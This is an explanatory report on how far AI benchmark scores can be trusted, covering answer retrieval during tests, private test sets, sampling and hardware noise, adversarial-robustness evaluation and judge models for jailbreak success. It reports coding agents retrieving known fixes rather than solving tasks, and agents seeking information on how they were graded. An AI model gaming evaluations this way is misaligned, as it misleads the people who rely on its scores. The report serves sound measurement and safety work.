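Whether a model retrieves answers depends on what it does in a particular run, so a benchmark's builder can't certify that future scores will be free of retrieval, as *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out. Whoever runs the test has to control the runtime environment and check the record of what the agent did. Angulo and colleagues don't count an instruction not to look for answers as a control, because it relies on the model to obey.

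A search can help a model even if it doesn't return the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between results that only identify the benchmark, results that contain the passage a question came from, and results that contain both the question and its answer.

In a 2026 study, the coding company Cursor examined retrieval on SWE-Bench Pro (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). A model reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting, without being shown which had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as ones where the agent had retrieved a known fix rather than worked one out. When Cursor isolated the agent more strictly, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

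The score fell much less than the 63% figure might suggest. If that share applied to the run that scored 87.1%, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the score. Opus lost only 14 points under stricter isolation, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the fix. Finding or remembering an answer raises the score only when the model would otherwise have failed the task.

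The 14 points may overstate the benefit of retrieval, because isolation can also remove help that a programmer could legitimately use. Jain notes that access to a project's wider context is part of what some benchmarks test. Agents also tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor's prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

Cursor sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, and has its own benchmark based on private code, so it has an interest in the outcome. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Cursor says it doesn't consider the higher figure reliable. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point. Differences like these can change a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer was 0.15 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting under the usual conditions and 3.6 points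 behind it under strict isolation.

Retrieval is sometimes less common. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found that retrieval had produced a successful solution in at least 0.1% of the records for SWE-bench Verified and at least 0.3% of those for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The models and conditions differed from Cursor's.

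Hamin and Edelman distinguish retrieval from *grader gaming*, in which a model exploits a fault in the scoring. An agent may also look for information about the grader instead of the answers. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had sought information on how they were scored. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

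### Private test sets

Keeping the test secret prevents developers from accidentally training on its items and keeps answer keys off the public web. OpenAI's February audit recommended more privately written benchmarks for this reason. Public tasks vary in exposure, though, and the same probe found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret does not prevent every kind of leak. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical test based on published case reports, which a model may have read in training. A model may also have trained on later news that reveals the answer to a forecasting question, or on so many problems of the same type that it can follow a familiar pattern without the intended reasoning. If the source material is online, an agent with web access can look it up during the test.

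Testing models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic meant sending the new GSM8K-style problems to those companies' servers, so the researchers kept a few extra problems back in case the others leaked. For data security, Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath through another hosting company, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. That host returned so many errors that Epoch AI tested the model on only a random 100 of the 290 problems in the main set, which made the score less precise.

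The bigger drawback of keeping problems private is that outsiders can't check the answer key. Several independent groups have found faults in MMLU and SWE-bench because anyone can read the items. Only 12 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems were public, so outsiders could do little to find the errors that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026. The main set dates from February 2025, so readers had to rely on the benchmark's owner to find those errors for more than a year.

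A private test may not be equally private for every developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Its competitors can't study that subset, and outsiders can't check how OpenAI used it, though none of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems.

Publishing the test later is one compromise. Zhang, Da and colleagues promised to release their problems in June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95% accuracy. A fixed date lets outsiders eventually check the answer key, but any errors they find will already have affected the published scores. Ganhotra proposes that leaderboards publish their checks for leaks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of the items. For a private benchmark, readers would still have to trust whoever chose the subset.

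## How much do chance, software and hardware change a score?

A model's score would change if someone repeated the test, even with a correct answer key, a fair grader and no leaked answers. The benchmark's builder could have picked different items, the model could have answered the same items differently, or the machines could have run out of memory. Each of these can move a score on popular coding benchmarks by a few percentage points, often as much as the lead a developer announces for a new model. Errors in the answer key push every run in the same direction, so repeating the test doesn't expose them.

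### Sampling error

Suppose a model passes a share p of n items, and that the items are independent draws from a larger population of possible items. The standard error of its pass rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is roughly how far a model's measured pass rate typically falls from the rate it would have over the whole population of items. For a model that passes 80% of 500 items, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

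The formula underestimates the standard error when items come in groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may miss several questions about it, so the questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. When Miller allowed for the grouping, the standard error rose from 0.44 points to 1.34.

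### Comparing two models item by item

If two models are tested on different sets of 500 items and each scores about 80%, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or 2.5 points. One model would need a lead of about 5 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When both models are tested on the same items, some of the chance variation cancels out, because an easy set raises both scores.

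Suppose that model A passes 405 of 500 items and model B passes 395, a lead of 2 points. Items that both models pass or both fail don't help show which is better. If the models differ on only 20 items and A wins 15, the standard error of the lead is 0.9 points and A is probably better. If they differ on 50 items and A wins 30, the standard error is 1.4 points and the lead could easily be luck. A reader who sees only the totals can't tell which case applies.

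The general formula is

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a convenient rule for most benchmarks: the standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two equally accurate models, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5. By this rule, a lead on 500 items needs to be about 3.5 points when the models pass around 80%.

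### What reruns can and cannot fix

The standard error combines two kinds of random variation. Wang calls variation in a model's answers to a given item *prediction noise*, and variation from the choice of items *data noise*. Their variances add up to the total variance.

Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 400 of 500 tasks, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task. Both score about 80% on a single run, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The steady agent scores exactly 80% on every rerun, but this doesn't make the measurement perfectly precise, because the agent's score on a new set of 500 tasks would still typically differ from its true rate by 1.8 points. The erratic agent's score varies by about 1.8 points from run to run, and averaging ten runs would reduce its error to about 0.6 points.

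Most models fall somewhere between these two agents. Miller works through a case in which a model's chances of success on different items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Answering each item twice cuts the total variance by a third, and answering it four times cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

Repeats are more useful for comparing models. Similar models tend to do badly on the same items, so an item-by-item comparison removes much of the data noise and leaves mostly prediction noise, which averaging over repeats can reduce. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The table shows typical values, in percentage points, for models that solve about half the problems.

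| Method of comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Totals, one answer per item | 6 | 11 |
| Totals, averaged over repeated answers | 4 | 8 |
| Item by item, one answer per item | 4 | 8 |
| Item by item, averaged over repeated answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Wang also applied these methods to two versions of a model that began from the same point in training. Comparing their total scores on SWE-bench Verified showed nothing useful, but comparing them item by item put the better version ahead by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five successive training checkpoints raised this lead to 3.5 standard errors.

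Some benchmarks publish error bars that cover only the variation between reruns. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench for doing this with fewer than 100 tasks. Such error bars are appropriate if only those particular tasks matter, as with a list of famous unsolved problems, but they are too narrow for a claim about how well an agent does command-line work in general.

### Repeating the same test ten times

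Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary when the evaluator changes nothing. They used three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with extra training in coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They combined each model with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts at individual tasks.

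Within each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with the same scaffold and settings. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, the best of ten runs will be about 2.3 points above the average. A developer who ran a model ten times and published only the best score could show a two-point lead over an identical model whose developer published the average.

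The number of runs that each agent needs depends on the size of the difference that an evaluator wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ points at the usual 5% standard, it is approximately

runs = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 1.5 points, a 2-point difference requires 9 runs of each agent and a 1-point difference requires 36, as Bjarnason and colleagues report. These numbers allow only for run-to-run variation. Nine runs could show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks without showing that it would be better on another 500.

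### Why outputs vary at temperature 0

Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much between runs at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperatures. This happened even though a model at temperature 0 always chooses the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always produce the same response.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and adding that to 1,000 would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

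The order of additions can change with how busy a server is. The server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes, so other people's traffic can change the rounding in a user's response. Another common explanation is that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that this is wrong for ordinary language-model use, since running exactly the same batch twice gives identical results.

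These differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After Thinking Machines changed the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The change also made the software slower. In a separate test, 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds instead of 26.

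A small difference in an agent's wording can change what it does next. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django's Paginator class at temperature 0. The model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

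Hardware can also change a score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four small models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, which differed in the type of graphics chip, the number of chips and the batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points across the setups. With the more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point in BF16.

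Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 scored about 64% at both. Miller advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise. On a true/false question, a model with a 60% chance of answering correctly will always be right at temperature 0, and a model with a 40% chance will always be wrong. This removes variation that repeated runs could have averaged out, but adds variation between questions that remains however many times the test is run.

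### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Coding agents write and run programs during a test, so their scores also depend on the computer they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

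The cause was how Anthropic had enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processing power for each task. A container has a *guaranteed allocation*, which the system reserves for it, and a separate *kill limit*, the level at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The official leaderboard uses a hosting service that lets containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

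Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts under strict enforcement to 0.5% without a cap, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended amount reduced the error rate from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was small enough to be chance (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced the error rate by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every attempt saved from crashing had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the increase. The rest must have come from agents that could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large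 software packages or running heavy test suites.

In one Terminal-Bench task, for example, an agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models first install the standard Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. A tight limit therefore rewards methods that use little memory, while a generous one also rewards agents that make good use of a powerful machine. Both are reasonable things to test, but scores from the two settings aren't comparable.

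Anthropic found the same pattern with several of its own models, though the size of the effect varied. It hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory levels, and the score was 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory than at the baseline.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit, with enough room between them for brief spikes. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a kill limit of three times the recommended amount, which prevented most crashes without measurably making the test easier. Time limits can also affect scores. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but it did not measure the effect.

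### Prompts, harnesses and providers

How an evaluator prompts and connects to a model can affect its score more than memory does. In simple tests, the prompt often has little effect on modern reasoning models' scores, and the differences Epoch AI saw on GPQA-Diamond were not statistically significant. Scaffolds made a much bigger difference on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they give models different tools.

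Epoch AI suggests using one standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. A standard scaffold may suit some models better than others, but customising it for each model risks fitting it to the benchmark.

The interface through which the harness calls a model can also affect the score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface, and MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. These figures come from the developers, who have a reason to prefer the setup in which their models do best. But an outside evaluator who ignored their advice about which interface to use might underestimate the models.

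For open models, the evaluator also has to choose a hosting company. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported running several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, with four runs per model and host. It counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts rejected requests because they were receiving too many. In another case, the setting that controls how much gpt-oss reasons did not reach the host correctly, so the model performed the same at the low, medium and high levels.

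Hosts handled the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Readers are most interested in a model's scores just after its release, which is also when hosting faults are most likely to lower them. Epoch AI tries to resolve all such errors before it publishes a score.

Leaving out items adds another kind of uncertainty. If a model solved 70% of the 477 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI used to test o3 and o4-mini, its score on the full 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23. The true range is likely narrower, but you can't tell from the score alone whether the missing tasks were unusually hard.

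Judge models add another source of variation. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated how much results depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In tests that involved judging safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that accounted for these choices. Adding test items narrows the usual error bars but doesn't reduce any bias from using one particular judge, so the true value becomes more likely to fall outside them.

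### Measurement noise and inconsistent models

Variation between runs makes a model's average score harder to measure, but a customer may need to know how large that variation is. The steady and erratic agents described earlier both average 80%. If each attempts every task four times, the steady agent succeeds on all four attempts for 80% of the tasks, while the erratic agent does so for only 41%.

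An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per run with one scaffold. In five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google DeepMind designed to measure this kind of inconsistency. The benchmark has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, in families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The main measure requires a model to answer every prompt in a family correctly on repeated attempts, which a Swedish news report describes as answering correctly 16 times in a row (Techkoll, *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje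 gång i nytt Deepmind-test*, 2026).

The five best of the 18 models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. On the strict measure, they passed an average of 85.8% of the families (range 80.5–92.4%). If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The five models did better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception.

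Kelly and colleagues define reliability as consistently producing correct answers, and exclude server stability. They used only single-turn questions, without tools or an agent harness, so that the results would reflect the model. This separation matters because the strict measure is very sensitive to outside faults. If server or grading errors spoiled one answer in 200, a perfect model would fail about 8% of the families, roughly as many as the best model failed.

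Related prompts can also reveal errors that repeating a single prompt might miss. With software like that of Thinking Machines, a model at temperature 0 would give the same answer to the same prompt every time. It could still answer three versions of a question correctly and get the fourth wrong, and a user might ask the fourth.

The results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that people find easy but on which models were already known to make mistakes. They also kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts.

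### What a two-point lead needs

Suppose two developers each run their own model once on SWE-bench Verified and report scores of 80% and 82%. By Wang's rule, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. With one run per model, a two-point lead would need about 1,500 tasks to reach the usual standard of significance. Repeated runs can reduce the number of tasks needed, provided the developers report how many runs they did and whether the published score is the average or the best.

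Developers should also publish each model's result on every item in every run. Anyone could then calculate the error of an item-by-item comparison between two models, which they couldn't calculate from the total scores alone. Miller recommends reporting the difference between the models, the standard error of that difference and the correlation between the models' results. The item-level results should also show which tasks the developers skipped, and whether they counted crashes and truncated responses as failures, retried them or left them out.

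A reader also needs to know the conditions of the test:

- the version of the harness, with its prompts, tools and time limits
- the temperature, reasoning setting, hosting company and interface
- the guaranteed allocation and kill limit for each container
- whether the agent had network access, which might let it look up a published fix
- the judge model and its instructions, if there was one

Even when these details are published, comparing two models fairly requires running both under the same conditions or showing that the differences in setup don't matter. If one model had more memory or a better scaffold, extra runs would only measure the combined effect of model and setup more precisely. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agentic coding leaderboards until the setups are documented and matched. That threshold seems too low for scores from different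 scaffolds, because changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points.

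## Have measurements of adversarial robustness held up?

Most published figures for how well image classifiers resist attack have proved too high. When other researchers repeated the tests with stronger attacks, nearly every defence did worse than its developers had reported, and a few offered no protection. Tests of language models can also understate robustness. A judge model usually decides whether an attack succeeded, and a lenient judge makes attacks look more effective than they are.

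### Corrupted images and unfamiliar settings

Some robustness tests involve no adversary. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by damaging the ImageNet test photographs in 15 ways, including blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the test measures how well a model handles types of damage that weren't in its training data.

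Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network:

CE = Σ E(s) / Σ E_AlexNet(s)

Here E(s) is the error rate at severity s, and the sums run over the five severities. The average over all 15 corruptions is 100% for AlexNet by definition and 76.7% for ResNet-50, a later network. ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet much more on clean images, with an error rate of 23.9% compared with 43.5%.

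A second measure counts only the errors that the corruption adds, and by this measure Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress between the two generations of networks. Suppose fog raises an old model's error rate from 40% to 70% and a new model's from 20% to 52%. The new model makes fewer errors in fog, but fog adds 32 percentage points to its error rate and only 30 to the old model's, so by this measure the new model is no more robust to fog.

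Damaged photographs are only a rough substitute for the changes that occur when a model is in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets with real changes of setting. In one, a model learns to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. In a second, a model classifies land use in satellite images and is scored on its accuracy in the region where it does worst. One model classified 55.3% of images from the Americas correctly and 32.8% of those from Africa.

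Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. Koh and colleagues, who introduced the WILDS benchmark, cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images. They left out of WILDS datasets in which the change of setting made little difference, including one on recognising objects from self-driving cars in different places. WILDS can therefore measure how well models handle harmful changes of setting, but not how common such changes are.

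Both tests use fixed images, so different people can run the same model on them and get nearly the same accuracy. Adversarial robustness is harder to measure because the evaluator has to search for the inputs that cause failures.

### What a failed attack shows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about what the adversary knows and may change. In a common threat model for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the adversary has full knowledge of the model and may change each colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Changes this small don't alter what the picture shows.

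A model's *robust accuracy* is the share of images that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, too many to try every combination of changes, and no efficient method of calculating the exact answer is known even for very small networks. Evaluators instead attack the model by searching for changes that cause errors, then count the images it still classifies correctly.

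If an attack finds a permitted change that fools the model, the model is not robust on that image. If the attack finds nothing, there may be no such change, or the attack may have missed it. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*. Other methods prove that no permitted change can fool the model on a particular image, which gives a lower bound:

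share proved robust ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The two bounds are occasionally close. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the proved share was 93.32% and accuracy under attack was 93.96%. More often the proved share is far too low to be informative, so most evaluations rely on attacks alone.

Using several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy if the evaluator combines their results image by image. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. One attack fools it on 40 of these and another on 45, with 30 images in common. Together they fool it on 55, so its robust accuracy is at most 35%. Averaging the separate results of 50% and 45% would give 47.5%. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the faults of an earlier benchmark.

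A weak attack thus makes a defence look more robust than it is, much as weak software tests make a faulty patch look correct. Developers usually test their own defences, and the less effective their attack, the better their result. Their claim is also harder to establish because, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they have to show that no attack can succeed, while one successful attack is enough to refute a defence.

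### Defences that hid the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The attack uses this information to change the image in small steps that push the model towards a mistake. A defence can stop the attack by making the model harder to fool or simply by making the gradient useless.

For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attack which direction to change the pixels in. But a slightly larger change, still within the limit, can push pixels into the next brightness level and fool the model. An attacker who can estimate the direction in some other way will find these adversarial examples.

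Athalye and colleagues call this problem *obfuscated gradients*. They examined nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were meant to resist an adversary with full knowledge of the model, but none came with a mathematical proof that it would. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks designed to get around the problem defeated six of these completely and one partly. Used alone, the six defences left models with 0% to 9% accuracy under attack.

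The remaining two defences were forms of *adversarial training*, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the model to classify them correctly. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, which was consistent with its developers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues also describe five signs of obfuscated gradients. Each is a case in which an attack with an advantage does no better than one without it:

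- An attack that takes a single step beats one that takes many.
- An attacker without access to the model's internals beats one with access.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some images.
- Random changes fool the model where the gradient-based attack does not.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

All five signs suggest a fault in the attack, so the evaluator shouldn't credit the defence when they appear. Researchers then began to treat the absence of all five as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because the signs don't identify every case of gradient obfuscation.

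### Thirteen defences tested with adaptive attacks

After these failures, developers tested their defences more thoroughly by using *adaptive attacks*, which are designed for a particular defence with knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no papers on new defences included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

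Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they chose from three leading conferences, although the developers had tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences did not offer even partial protection, and their accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model. The developers of all but one defence replied and accepted the result.

The successful attacks used known techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it enough to their own. Others had chosen the wrong numerical objective for their attack to maximise. Even a perfect search for the input that maximises an objective can fail if a high value doesn't reliably correspond to a mistake by the model.

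Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas, and picked only one when they expected several to fail in the same way, so the failure of all 13 doesn't estimate the failure rate for all defences. But they chose the 13 before they knew the results and reported on all of them. The result is therefore good evidence that including an adaptive attack doesn't, by itself, make a paper's robustness figure reliable.

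### A standard attack and a public leaderboard

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove the developer's choices from the test. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, three that use gradients and one that uses only the model's output scores. If any of the four makes the model misclassify an image, that image counts as a failure.

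Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them and 0.03 points higher for the other. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. They also tested nine models with random components, and robust accuracy was lower than reported for all nine, by more than 10 points for seven.

Unlike most corrections to answer keys, these results overturned the ranking. The table shows the seven models with the highest reported robust accuracy among 25 that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 under the threat model described above.

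| Reported rank | Reported accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7 | 36.5 | 17 |
| 2 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 22 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 60.6 | 36.6 | 16 |
| 5 | 58.6 | 29.4 | 21 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 53.4 | 4 |
| 7 | 57.4 | 54.9 | 3 |

Some developers had used only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not drops of 30 or 40 points. Wrong answer keys tend to preserve rankings because they affect most models in similar ways. But a weak attack mainly helps the defences that interfere with it, so a defence could reach the top of the old ranking because it was hard to test. The adversarially trained model that had survived in 2018 lost only three points and rose from 17th to 10th.

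AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. One defence sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero, which makes the network's gradient nearly useless to an attacker. The defence's developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. One of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks failed on every image, while its gradient-free attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%. The suite's four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. When Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the gradient-free attack 30 times from different random starting points, accuracy fell to 7.4%.

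RobustBench, their public leaderboard, flags a result as possibly unreliable if the gradient-free attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based ones. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting developers' figures, and they invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. The leaderboard shows both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy anyone has found. By 2021 it contained more than 120 evaluations.

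RobustBench also restricts which defences can enter. A model must have usable gradients, give the same output whenever it gets the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure on every input. Standard attacks are unreliable on models that break these rules, although such models could still be robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable results for fewer models.

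*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3% and 51% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, a standard test, and on the others it did about as well or better. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. The tool's results suggest that part of the work can be automated, though they too are only upper bounds on robustness.

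Adversarial training has held up best, but it has drawbacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly to large models, protects only against the kinds of change used in training, and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The loss of accuracy is hard to see on RobustBench, which lists no ordinary models for comparison. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds them and finds that recent robust models have narrowed the gap in ordinary accuracy but not closed it. In *Position* (2026), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues argue that language-model defences can likewise resist the attacks used to train them but fail against attacks with a different objective.

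### When a judge model decides whether an attack worked

Grading an attack on an image classifier is simple, because the model either gives the right label or doesn't. In most attacks on language models, the attacker wants a response that the model should refuse to give, and someone has to decide whether the response is harmful. There are usually too many responses for people to read, so researchers use a judge model. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts whose responses the judge labels harmful, so it depends on the judge as well as on the model under attack.

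A judge's mistakes distort this rate just as a faulty grader's mistakes distort a coding score. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested a widely used judge from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. On ordinary examples, the judge caught 88% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 22% of harmless ones. With those rates, an attack that truly succeeds 50% of the time would be reported as succeeding 55% of the time, which is fairly accurate, but one that truly succeeds 5% of the time would be reported as succeeding about 25% of the time.

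The judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, would be 80% for the first attack and 17% for the second. The judge is the same in both cases, but the second attack produces far more harmless responses that it can wrongly flag. Precision measured on one attack may therefore be badly wrong for another.

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from false alarms. Researchers often count such an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its responses. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n attempts is

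1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a judge mistakes 1% of refusals for successful attacks, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 63% in 100 attempts and almost 100% in 1,000. Best-of-N, an attack that tries many slightly altered versions of the same request, can use up to 10,000 attempts. Real errors aren't independent, since a judge may reject all of a model's refusals for the same reason, but even a small error rate matters with this many attempts.

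### The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared judge models with people. The researchers used five attack methods on four open models, with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted any rating of 3 or more as harmful. They labelled 2,370 themselves and hired contractors for the other 4,272. One passage in the paper gives the total as 6,442, but these two figures add up to 6,642.

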